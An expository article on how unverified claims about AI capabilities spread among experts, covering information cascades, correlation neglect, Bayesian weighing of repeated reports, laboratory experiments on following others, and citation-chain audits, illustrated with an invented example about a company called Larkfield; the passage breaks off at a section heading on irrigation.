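# How unverified claims about AI capabilities and risks spread through expert discourse

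## What an unverified claim is and how claims about AI travel

People who study, forecast or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) rely every day on claims they have not checked. A forecaster reads that a model solved an open problem in mathematics, or a civil servant hears that a company skipped a safety test, and each passes the claim on, often without opening the document that contains the evidence. This is usually sensible, because people who checked everything would get little done. But a claim can gain authority each time someone repeats it, while the evidence for it remains just as thin. Economists and philosophers studied this process long before today's AI models existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

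### The terms

An *unverified claim* is a claim that the person repeating it has not checked against the evidence it rests on. If a man hears from a neighbour that the 8:15 train isn't running and tells a colleague without checking, his claim is unverified, even if it is true. "Unverified" describes what the speaker did, so the same sentence can be verified when one person says it and unverified when another repeats it. Rumour researchers have similarly had to insist that a rumour need not be false. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) criticises work that took rumours to be false by definition, and counts as a rumour anything whose truth is still open when people post it. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) instead emphasises origin, treating a rumour as a claim, true or false, that comes from an unofficial source. Origin is a poor guide for claims about AI, because a company's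 announcement of its own result is official, but the person forwarding it has usually checked nothing.

The *primary source* for a claim is the document, dataset or witness where the evidence for it first appears. For a claim about what a dinner cost, the primary source is the restaurant bill, not someone's memory of the price.

*Deference* means adopting another person's belief because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons for it, as when a visitor asks a friend who knows the town where to get coffee and goes there. *Deferring*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, argues for deference on the grounds that somebody else has better judgement on most questions, and that it is often possible to work out who. The essay's greater concern is long chains of deference. When people defer to others who are themselves deferring, nobody can tell how many of them reached the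 view separately, and if the person at the start of the chain changes their mind, the rest take a while to follow. It helps to keep track of one's *independent impression*, which is the belief one would hold based on the evidence one has assessed, before adjusting for what others think.

An *information cascade* occurs when successive people each follow those before them whatever their own evidence says, so that their choices add no new information. For example, diners might ignore their guidebook and join the queue at the restaurant next door because other people are queuing there. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, mention a more serious case of people learning from others' choices, in which patients refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the line had refused them. In the standard economic model of a cascade,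 every follower reasons correctly.

*Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating reports that share one origin as independent evidence. For example, a listener hears four friends call a film dull and counts four opinions, though three of them never saw it and are repeating what the fourth said. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, give the example of newspapers that draw on the same press agency.

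In *circular sourcing*, a claim appears to have several sources, but they draw on one another or on one origin. For example, a woman guesses aloud that the office will close early, hears the guess back from a colleague after lunch, and takes it as confirmation. Some well-known cases involve Wikipedia. In 2009, someone added the wrong release year to its article on a Casio watch. The BBC repeated the year in 2011, and editors then had trouble removing the error because the BBC is normally a reliable source.

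### Three sorts of claim, and who can check them

Claims about *capability and progress* concern what models can do and how fast they are improving. Some can be checked from the paper alone. If a company publishes a proof that its model found, any competent mathematician can check it, and so can a proof-checking program if the proof is in the right format. A benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right) is harder to check, because somebody has to run the same tasks on the same model under the same settings, which takes access to the model and sometimes a lot of money. If the company hasn't released the model, only the company and people it grants access can do this.

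Claims about *company conduct*, for example that a firm staged a demonstration or cut its safety testing short, rest on internal records and on what staff remember. Outsiders can compare a company's published promises with its published documents, but only an employee, an auditor with access, a court or a regulator can check further. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers ought to reveal about the models they use in-house. Outsiders mostly have to guess at these things, such as how long the models run without a human steering them or what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

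A claim about an *incident* is a claim that a system did something harmful or unintended, in a test or in ordinary use. The best evidence is the log, which records the model's instructions and what it did. Whoever runs the system holds the log, though a victim outside the company may also have some records. People with access to the same model can try to reproduce the behaviour, but success shows only that the model can behave that way, and failure may mean only that the company has since changed the model. It also matters a great deal whether the testers set up the scene to provoke the behaviour, which a reader can't tell without the log or a full write-up.

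### One invented claim, from test to forecast

Suppose that Larkfield, an imaginary company, tests an internal snapshot of its model Pilot-4 from early March on fifty short programs, each with one planted fault. The model gets ten tries at repairing each program, and a checking script keeps any try that works. Pilot-4 repairs 31 of the fifty programs (62%), and 18 (36%) on the first try alone. With so few programs, the 62% has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that would fit the result) of about 48% to 74%. Perhaps six people have opened the spreadsheet that contains these details.

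Larkfield's staff write up the result in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The summary says "Pilot-4 repairs 62% of faults in a new 50-program test", and the ten tries are mentioned only in an appendix. The test conditions are therefore the first details to be lost, although nobody has hidden them. Much the same would happen if an academic team posted a preprint, a paper made public before other scientists have reviewed it. Real system cards have the same weakness, or worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed how outside organisations were testing the most capable models as of December 2025, found that public reports often left out the details of the method and sometimes didn't name the testers.

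A researcher at another lab reads the summary and posts, "Pilot-4 now fixes most software bugs." The 62% result does count as most, but the post leaves out the interval, which reached down to 48%, and the fact that the test used short programs with one planted fault each. A newsletter writer on deadline works from the post and writes that Larkfield's AI fixes most software bugs, omitting the model version. Readers who use Larkfield's public product will assume the claim is about that product, though it may be an older or smaller model that nobody put through the test.

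A reporter then picks up the claim from the newsletter and runs it under the headline "AI can now repair software on its own, researchers say". The headline omits the success rate and replaces "Larkfield" with "researchers", which hides the fact that the company assessed its own work. (In a real case, people at the AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 of substantial errors in news articles about their forecasts, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.) Four months later, a policy analyst who needs one sentence on automation for a briefing writes that AI systems can already maintain software autonomously, and cites the news story in a footnote. The analyst has changed "repair" to the broader "maintain", and the text no longer gives a date or names the company.

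Finally, a forecaster estimating when AI will take over software work reads the briefing, the news story and the newsletter, counts them as three sources, and moves the estimate a year earlier. If the newsletter then reports the new forecast as a sign that the bug-fixing result was real, the sourcing has become circular.

Nobody in the chain lied. The sentence in the briefing may be true by the time ministers read it, if some newer model can maintain software, but nothing in the chain gives a reason to think so. The same process can also make a result look smaller. A sceptic who opened the appendix could have accurately posted that Pilot-4 fails on nearly two bugs out of three on its first try, and people repeating the post could have left out "on its first try" just as easily as others left out "in ten tries".

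### Why checking is hard in this field

Lack of time is the first obstacle to stopping the Pilot-4 claim as it spreads. Reviewers can take months to assess a preprint, and a system card doesn't have to go to a journal, so the post, the newsletter and the news story can all come out before any formal review.

The strongest models are also often ones that outsiders cannot use. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used its Mythos model while it was still in development. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use only, and a fifth expected a public release. These are the expectations of a small group. One participant described how a company could train a large model, never sell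 it, and use it to train the cheaper models that customers get.

The law helps only partly. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how developers use each model. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose or make public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, so they would need oversight powers to get the information that oversight depends on.

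That leaves companies reporting on themselves. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. Developers who grant more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and whether the results are made public. Several of these authors work at organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in concluding that more auditing is needed, though they have a less obvious interest in how they describe who has access now.

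A comparison from medicine can help readers judge how much self-reporting should count against a result. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of that gap may not reflect bias, since companies presumably prefer to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. But the gap is large, and a reader of system cards would be unwise to assume that whatever caused it does not also affect AI companies.

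Even a careful check goes out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding that was accurate when it was made can mislead within days or weeks. Someone who reran Larkfield's fifty programs in July could get a different figure from the one in March without either figure being wrong.

### Weighing a claim by odds

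There is a standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in the form that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) teaches, is then a single multiplication:

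posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test, and the same numbers apply to the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 4 that AI can repair most ordinary software faults unaided. A news story like the one above would appear with a probability of 90% if that were true and 30% if it were false, because the press runs such stories on weak grounds. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4. The story therefore raises the probability of the claim from 20% to about 43%, which still leaves it more likely false than true.

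If the forecaster also gives the newsletter and the briefing a ratio of 3 each, the odds become 1 to 4 times 27, which is 27 to 4, or 87%. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the reports are conditionally independent, which means that, given whether the claim is true, the appearance of one report doesn't change the probability of the others. These three documents are far from meeting this condition because they all derive from one system card.

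Goldman shows that repeating a claim adds evidence for it only if the repeater is more likely to repeat it when it is true than when it is false. If the newsletter writer would have passed on Larkfield's claim either way, then once Larkfield's own statement has been counted, the ratio of those two probabilities is exactly 1, and the newsletter doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. The same goes for someone who passes on only 40% of what Larkfield announces, if they are as likely to pass on false claims as true ones. A reporter who tried Pilot-4 on some broken code would add evidence, because that reporter could have found the claim false and dropped it. So would a reporter who checked Larkfield's reasoning for errors.

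The philosopher David Coady disputes this in *When experts disagree*. He argues that the principle that non-independent opinions add nothing does not always hold, that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that its failure matters for how people should treat rumours. For example, a newsletter writer who has learned which companies exaggerate, and who repeats only claims from the others, will pass on more truths than falsehoods without opening a paper. But Goldman's test would give that writer credit too, so the two views seem to differ little in practice for a chain like Pilot-4's.

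It is less clear whether novices should assume that an expert they don't know formed a view independently. Goldman rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is evidence against it, because people in one field so often share an influence. Goldman's caution seems the better default in AI, where one system card can prompt a week of commentary.

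Several different kinds of evidence bear on how often real claims spread the way Pilot-4's did. Laboratory experiments can show that people follow others against their own evidence, because the experimenter knows what each person saw, but the stakes are small and the puzzles artificial. Audits of citations measure how often citations are wrong, but not whether any reader was misled. Platform records show who shared a link without opening it, while surveys depend on people knowing, and admitting, whose opinion they borrowed. Traced cases are the most direct evidence, since they follow an actual AI claim back to its source, but people mostly trace claims that already look suspicious, so even a large collection of cases can't show how often claims spread this way.

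## Models and laboratory tests of following others

Most laboratory research on following others tests some version of one model. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) proposed it in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* to explain why people in one place so often behave alike and why their shared behaviour can collapse quickly. Older theories attributed the likeness to punishment of deviants or a desire to fit in. Those forces get stronger as more people join, so they don't easily explain the collapses.

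### How a cascade starts

In the model, people decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is as likely to be true as false. In the paper, the decision is whether to adopt a behaviour, but the arithmetic is the same. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a *signal*, which points the right way with a fixed probability. Each person also sees all earlier decisions, but not the signals behind them. Nobody gains from agreeing with the others. Everyone reasons correctly, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

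Take signals that are right 70% of the time, and suppose the claim is true. Ruth goes first and has only her own signal, so she accepts with probability 0.7. Sam sees her accept and can tell what her signal was. If his signal is favourable too, he accepts. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he flips a coin. The same happens in reverse if Ruth rejects. The possible results after two people are:

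- Both accept: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595
- Both reject: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195
- They disagree: 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.21

Tessa goes third. If Ruth and Sam both accepted, she knows that Ruth's signal was favourable and that Sam's probably was, though he may have had an unfavourable signal and flipped a coin. Two acceptances have a probability of 0.595 if the claim is true and, because the model is symmetric, 0.195 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.05 in favour of the claim. An unfavourable signal of her own has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, against it. Tessa therefore accepts whatever her signal is, which starts an information cascade. The fourth person knows that she would have accepted anyway, so they learn nothing from her choice and face the same decision she did, as does everyone after them.

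If Ruth and Sam disagree, their signals cancel and Tessa decides as if she were first. The chance that no cascade has begun falls to about 4% after four people and 0.04% after ten, so almost every sequence ends in a cascade. The share that end in a correct one is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75%. In the other 25%, everyone ends up rejecting a true claim, and if the claim is false, everyone ends up accepting it equally often. For signals of any accuracy p, the chance of a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. Even when signals are right 90% of the time, about 6% of cascades are wrong.

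A success rate of 75% is poor for a crowd. Ruth is right 70% of the time alone, so the people who come later gain only five percentage points from watching others, however many there are. Eleven people who judged separately and then took a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that watching other people's choices always yields less than half the improvement that seeing their evidence would. With 70% signals, it yields less than a fifth. The order of the evidence also matters. If two favourable signals precede two unfavourable ones, everyone accepts, but if the same four signals come in the opposite order, everyone rejects.

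The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published the same idea in 1992, using a different model. Each person in Banerjee's model picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns something only by matching a hidden number exactly. Some people get no signal about the hidden number, while others get one that is either exactly right or pure noise and can't tell which. Because a near miss earns nothing, copying someone else's number can be better than adjusting it towards one's own evidence. The crowd can therefore settle on a wrong number even though it has infinitely many to choose from.

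### What breaks a cascade

The likelihood ratio stays at 3.05 however large the crowd gets. If a million people have accepted the claim since Ruth and Sam, none of them has added any evidence, and an observer who understood the process would still give the claim a 75% chance of being true. Long-standing agreement of this sort is therefore easy to overturn.

Suppose somebody publishes a new piece of evidence against the claim, no more accurate than one person's private signal. The odds fall from 3.05:1 to about 1.3:1. The next person with an unfavourable signal then reaches odds of about 0.56:1 and rejects the claim, so private signals affect decisions again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public evidence when signals are 75% accurate. Without any, about 81% of crowds of a thousand people end in a correct cascade. An average of one public release per thousand people raises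 this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

They suggest a possible real example from a New Mexico village with 84 growers. The share planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

A latecomer with better evidence than the rest can also break a cascade, and so can someone who overrates their own evidence and acts on it. Even a suspicion that the facts have changed may be enough. The 2021 survey gives an example in which there is a 5% chance that the right answer switches just before the 101st person decides. That person goes back to using their own signal, and the crowd reverses itself a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes. Cascades about what AI models can do should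 be prone to this kind of break, since a new model can change the answer within weeks, but a cascade about what a company did last March can't break this way because the facts are already fixed.

More information at the start can make matters worse, though. If Ruth's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, Sam always follows her, and so does everybody after him. The crowd is then right 71% of the time, instead of the 75% it would have reached if Ruth's signal had also been 70% accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior. Some courts still do, including those of the US Navy, and this stops the senior judge's opinion from settling the case before the others have given theirs.

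### When followers miscount

Everyone in the 1992 model knows how little evidence the crowd's agreement provides. People who neglect correlation overestimate that evidence, and their error grows quickly with the number of times a report is repeated. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees five people repeat one report that has a likelihood ratio of 3. Counting the report once raises the probability to 25%. Counting it twice raises it to 50%, and counting it five times multiplies the odds by 3⁵, giving 27 to 1, or 96%.

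In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, the economists Eyster and Rabin (2010) modeled this mistake among people who act in sequence. Each person reasons correctly except for believing that everyone earlier acted on a private signal alone. The effect is clearest when people announce exactly how confident they are instead of just yes or no. Correct reasoners do very well in that setting because they can work out every earlier signal from the announcements. Naive people count the first signal again each time it reaches them through someone else's opinion. The third person gives Ruth's signal a weight of two, the fourth four, and the fifth eight, and the weight keeps doubling with each person after that.

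The table below shows a case in which each signal has a 70% chance of being right and the prior odds are even. The first two signals are wrong and all the later ones are right.

| Person | Own signal | Belief in the wrong answer, reasoning correctly | Belief in the wrong answer, reasoning naively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | wrong | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | right | 50% | 97% |
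| 5 | right | 30% | 99.9% |
| 6 | right | 16% | 99.9999% |

From the third person on, every signal favours the truth, yet the naive group grows more confident in the error. In an ordinary cascade, followers know that they may well be wrong. Eyster and Rabin showed that naive followers become confident even when they are mistaken, which can leave them worse off on average than if they had never seen what others thought.

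Correct reasoning here feels unnatural. The fifth person should combine their own signal with the fourth person's announcement and ignore the first three people, because the fourth person's announcement already reflects their views. When one person's influence arrives by several routes, correct reasoning can even require *anti-imitation*, moving away from some people's opinions to cancel out the double counting.

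### One AI signal that everybody sees

People's opinions can share an origin even if nobody copies anybody, because everyone looked at the same thing first. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) models a case of this. Some social media platforms label news stories with an AI's prediction of whether they are false. In the model, each reader has a private impression of the story and sees the same label as everyone else, along with earlier readers' verdicts.

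The outcome depends on whether the label is at least as accurate as one reader's own impression. Suppose readers' impressions are right 70% of the time and the label is right 85% of the time. A first reader who disagrees with the label weighs its likelihood ratio of 5.67 against 2.33 for their own impression, and goes with the label. The second reader is in the same position, because the first reader's verdict doesn't reveal that reader's impression. Every reader therefore follows the label, even when it is wrong. If the label is right only 60% of the time, its ratio is 1.5, and the first reader trusts their own impression instead. Some human evidence then enters the record before a cascade begins.

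If ten readers all agree with the stronger label, their verdicts together contain only the evidence of that one label, so the odds that they are right are still 5.67 to 1, a probability of 85%. Someone who treated the verdicts as ten independent judgements would calculate odds of nearly 4,800 to 1, and the overestimate would grow with each additional reader.

A stronger label also has a drawback. When readers follow it from the start, they never overturn it, whether it is right or wrong. With the weaker label, the crowd reaches the right verdict 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. Lu and colleagues calculate that, for readers who are right 70% of the time, following the label from the start gives better results overall only if the label is right more than about 84.5% of the time. In their simulations, giving readers independent AI predictions instead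 of one shared prediction helped a good deal.

Lu and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of judgements, in each of which 11 participants assessed a news story. Participants relied on the AI less than they should have. It was right 75% of the time and their own impressions only about 51.5% of the time, hardly better than chance, so correct reasoners would have followed the AI immediately. The average participant gave it about half the weight of their own impression, but roughly three and a half times the weight of one earlier verdict. About a fifth of participants belonged to a group that weighed the AI at least as heavily as their own impression. These estimates come from a single experiment in which the same people judged several stories, so the exact weights may not hold elsewhere. The algebra would be the same if the shared signal came from another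 source, such as a benchmark chart that every commentator has seen.

### What people do in experiments

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reported the first experiment to document cascades. The experimenters chose one of two urns at random. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse, so a single ball matched the correct urn two times in three. Six students took turns looking privately at one ball from the chosen urn, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it was. They earned money for correct guesses. In 56 rounds of the symmetric version, early announcements favoured one urn strongly enough to start a cascade, and a cascade formed in 41 of those rounds. Some of the cascades settled on the wrong urn.

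People do follow others against their own evidence, but often less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined the data from 13 such experiments to work out which choice would have paid best in each situation. The average player contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although a player trying to earn as much as possible should do so once the odds pass 1 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most players failed to do so, and an earlier version of the paper estimated that they earned 53% of what they could have.

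The size of this effect is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it. They repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, most of them from the same experiments. They found that where following others was right, players made the right choice 60% of the time, compared with the 44% Weizsäcker had reported, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought. The estimated break-even odds fell to about 1.6 to 1. Players still relied too much on their own signals, but they were considerably better at learning from others than Weizsäcker had found.

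This seems to clash with the miscounting models, in which people trust the crowd far too much. Experiments on correlation neglect isolate that mistake. In Enke and Zimmermann's main experiment, participants estimated a hidden number from the independent estimates of four computers. One group of 47 people saw all four estimates. A second group of 47 saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each of which combined A's estimate with that of one other computer. Everybody in the second group knew how the averages were calculated and could undo them, so the two groups had the same information. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone who simply averaged those numbers got 9.88, because A's high estimate was included in all four.

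Enke and Zimmermann scored answers on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect of the correlation. The median score was 0.05 in the group that saw the plain estimates and 0.68 in the group that saw averages. A score of 0.68 corresponds to an answer of about 9.2 in the task above. Most people either undid the averages properly or took all the messages at face value, and few were in between.

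Raising the pay, which nearly doubled average earnings, barely reduced neglect (the median was 0.65). Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In a simpler version with only two messages, median neglect fell to 0. When participants worked with both displays side by side, which drew their attention to the difference, the large majority gave correct answers. Participants could evidently do the calculation, but many didn't notice that they needed to. This is a little encouraging, though readers of AI news are rarely shown who got their information from whom.

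Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested how such neglect affects a larger group. They recruited 1,040 people online and arranged them in 260 groups of 40, with each person taking part in ten groups. Members of a group guessed in turn which of two states was true, using a private signal and the guesses of some of the people before them. In half of the groups, each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess, and in the other half a 75% chance. Dasaratha and He calculated that if everyone reasoned correctly, the 33rd person in the 75% groups would guess right at least 96.8% of the time.

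Real participants did worse when they saw more of other people's guesses. Someone relying only on their private signal would be right 69.2% of the time. The last eight people were right about 78% of the time in sparsely connected groups and 73% in densely connected ones (p = 0.024). Naive reasoning predicts this, because in a dense network nearly everyone has seen the same few early guesses, and later guesses repeat them. A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. When the first 32 people saw only their own signals, which made their guesses independent, the last eight did better with more connections (72.5% in dense groups and 68.2% in sparse ones).

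Density had no clear effect on average accuracy across all 40 people, because extra connections helped early participants and hurt later ones. The harm can be greater in other arrangements. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people moved at a time, so correct reasoning required anti-imitation. Participants almost never did this, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

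### How people can follow too little and too much

Someone can give other people's views too little weight compared with their own evidence, as Weizsäcker found, and also neglect correlation by counting copies of one report as separate evidence. Suppose the forecaster with the 10% prior treats a report with a true likelihood ratio of 3 as if the ratio were only 1.5. After one report, the forecaster's belief is 14% when it should be 25%. After five copies of the same report, each counted separately, the odds are 1.5⁵ to 9 and the belief is 46%, though it should still be 25%. The forecaster's belief is too low after one or two copies and too high after three or more.

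Dasaratha and He make a similar point about their own result, noting that the naive model still predicts worse late guesses in dense groups even if some participants ignore others altogether. Overcounting earlier choices and trusting one's own signal too much can partly offset each other in a short sequence like Anderson and Holt's, where there are only a few earlier choices to overcount. They are less likely to do so when a hundred accounts have posted the same claim. People who trust their own signals too much also help everyone else, because their choices reveal those signals and the group keeps learning for longer than a group of perfect reasoners would.

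Following others can even help when their choices contain no new evidence. Agranov and colleagues told groups of eight that an urn held either six red balls and four green or the reverse, and asked them to guess the majority colour in each of twenty rounds. Each person drew one ball per round. In one version, with 82 participants, everybody could see everybody's draws. In another, with 152, they could also see each other's past guesses. The guesses were redundant, because anyone could have counted the balls, and a person prone to correlation neglect might well have been misled by them. (The whole experiment, with several other versions, had 606 participants.)

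People who could see others' guesses were right about 5% more often and were more likely to agree with each other. Seeing the guesses helped mostly when the evidence was weak, meaning that the two colours had come up about equally often. In those cases, people chose the colour ahead in the count 73% of the time without the guesses and 79% with them. When one colour was well ahead, participants paid little attention to the guesses. The most likely explanation is that people make errors when weighing a close count, and those errors partly cancel out across eight people. The version without guesses ran entirely online, while half the sessions of the version with guesses ran in a laboratory, but its laboratory and online sessions gave very similar results.

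This is consistent with the cascade model, in which the evidence stays private. Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which people saw others' guesses but not their draws. Seeing guesses also helped, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since extra people add little when nobody can see their evidence.

### From urns to experts

Experts who discuss AI differ from students in an urn experiment, partly because few of their claims are simply true or false. A forecaster can give a probability of 62%, or say that a model fixes short bugs but not long ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people's choices vary even slightly with their private evidence, others can keep learning from those choices, and a cascade normally doesn't form. But a graded result in a system card tends to become a yes or a no by the time it reaches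 a headline. Graded opinions also don't protect people who miscount the evidence, as the table of naive reasoners shows.

Experts can also talk to each other and check claims. If everyone in the 1992 model could see the earlier signals as well as the choices, the crowd would eventually get the right answer. An expert who reads the appendix and posts what it says has roughly the same effect as a public release of evidence in the model. But checking takes time, and most of the benefit goes to people who come later. When a claim already looks likely to be true, each person may reasonably leave the work to somebody else.

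Experts also face a harder task than the participants in these experiments, who usually knew how accurate the signals were and received independent ones by design. A researcher who sees a colleague endorse a claim often doesn't know whether the colleague read the paper, and two researchers from the same laboratory may share a blind spot even if they both read it. Lu and colleagues found hints of this in groups that sometimes settled on a verdict against the AI whether it was right or wrong.

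Anderson and Holt paid people for being right, but an expert's reputation may also suffer more from being wrong alone than from being wrong along with others. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the cascade experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming with the group, modelled on proceedings in which people have a reason to make their reports agree. They observed substantial cascades. Reputation can also give experts a reason to dissent, because an expert who shows that a popular claim is false gets attention for it. Surveys are a better way than urn experiments to measure how much AI researchers rely on well-known forecasters.

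Experience doesn't appear to solve the problem. The 2021 survey cites an experiment in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. These professionals are a better comparison for AI experts than students are, but they were still playing a game with artificial signals.

Finally, experts choose when to give their opinions rather than being assigned a turn. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed person will often decide first, because that person has the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. The earliest opinions on AI news may not be the best informed, however, because somebody who has read only the summary of a system card can post sooner than somebody who is still working through the appendix.

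## Audits of citation chains in the research literature

In an urn experiment, the experimenter knows what each person saw before guessing. Research papers provide a rougher record of what their authors had seen, because authors cite the works they rely on. A reader can trace a claim through these citations and check whether they lead to any evidence. An audit does this for every paper that makes the claim.

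The auditor searches for documents that state the claim and records the sentence that states it in each one, along with whatever that sentence cites. Each document becomes a point on a diagram, and each citation becomes an arrow from the citing document to the cited one. Citations made for other purposes don't count. The auditor then follows the arrows until they stop. A chain may end at a document with data on the claim, at one that states the claim without giving data or citing anyone, at one the auditor can't obtain, or at one that doesn't contain the claim, which makes the last link a dead-end citation.

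In the Pilot-4 example, the briefing's footnote leads to the news story, which credits "researchers" without citing a source. An auditor would record that the chain ends without data, even though Larkfield's spreadsheet exists.

Auditors often count *citation paths*, which are routes from one paper to another through one or more citations. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C by way of B. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of citations. A review article that cites ten papers and is cited by ten later ones accounts for 20 citations but lies on 120 paths. A huge number of paths therefore shows that papers cite each other densely, but it is a poor measure of how much evidence they have.

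### A claim about a muscle disease

Most later audits borrow their method from *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009), published in the medical journal *BMJ*. It examines how papers cited a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce and are injured by beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed this claim, with 675 citations among them, of which 636 supported the claim and 21 were critical. The supportive citations formed 220,553 paths from one paper to another.

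Greenberg compared how often ten papers with experimental data on the claim were cited. Four papers supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations.

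Greenberg calls this *citation bias*, the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain it, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. One of these two was never cited again by its own authors, although they cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

The network also showed amplification, the growth of a claim through citations to papers that repeat it without adding data. One review article lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold.

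Greenberg's third distortion, *invention*, covers several ways that citation can create a fact nobody has established. In *transmutation*, a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone. One laboratory paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing. In *diversion*, an author cites real content but changes its meaning. One team had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, and three papers cited this as confirmation. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

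To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities, by a measure similar to those search engines use to rank web pages. This suggests that one-sided citing was enough to make the claim look settled. Greenberg did no experiments on the muscle, so the claim could still be right.

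Greenberg suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade, but the 1992 model fits only loosely. Followers in that model knowingly set aside their own evidence. Many authors in this network may never have seen the critical data, because no review article mentioned it. They may also have had a reason to go along with the claim, since funders like proposals built on an established hypothesis. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. A cascade should also collapse once somebody exposes it, but medical claims sometimes survive being contradicted.

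### Two numbers about irrigation

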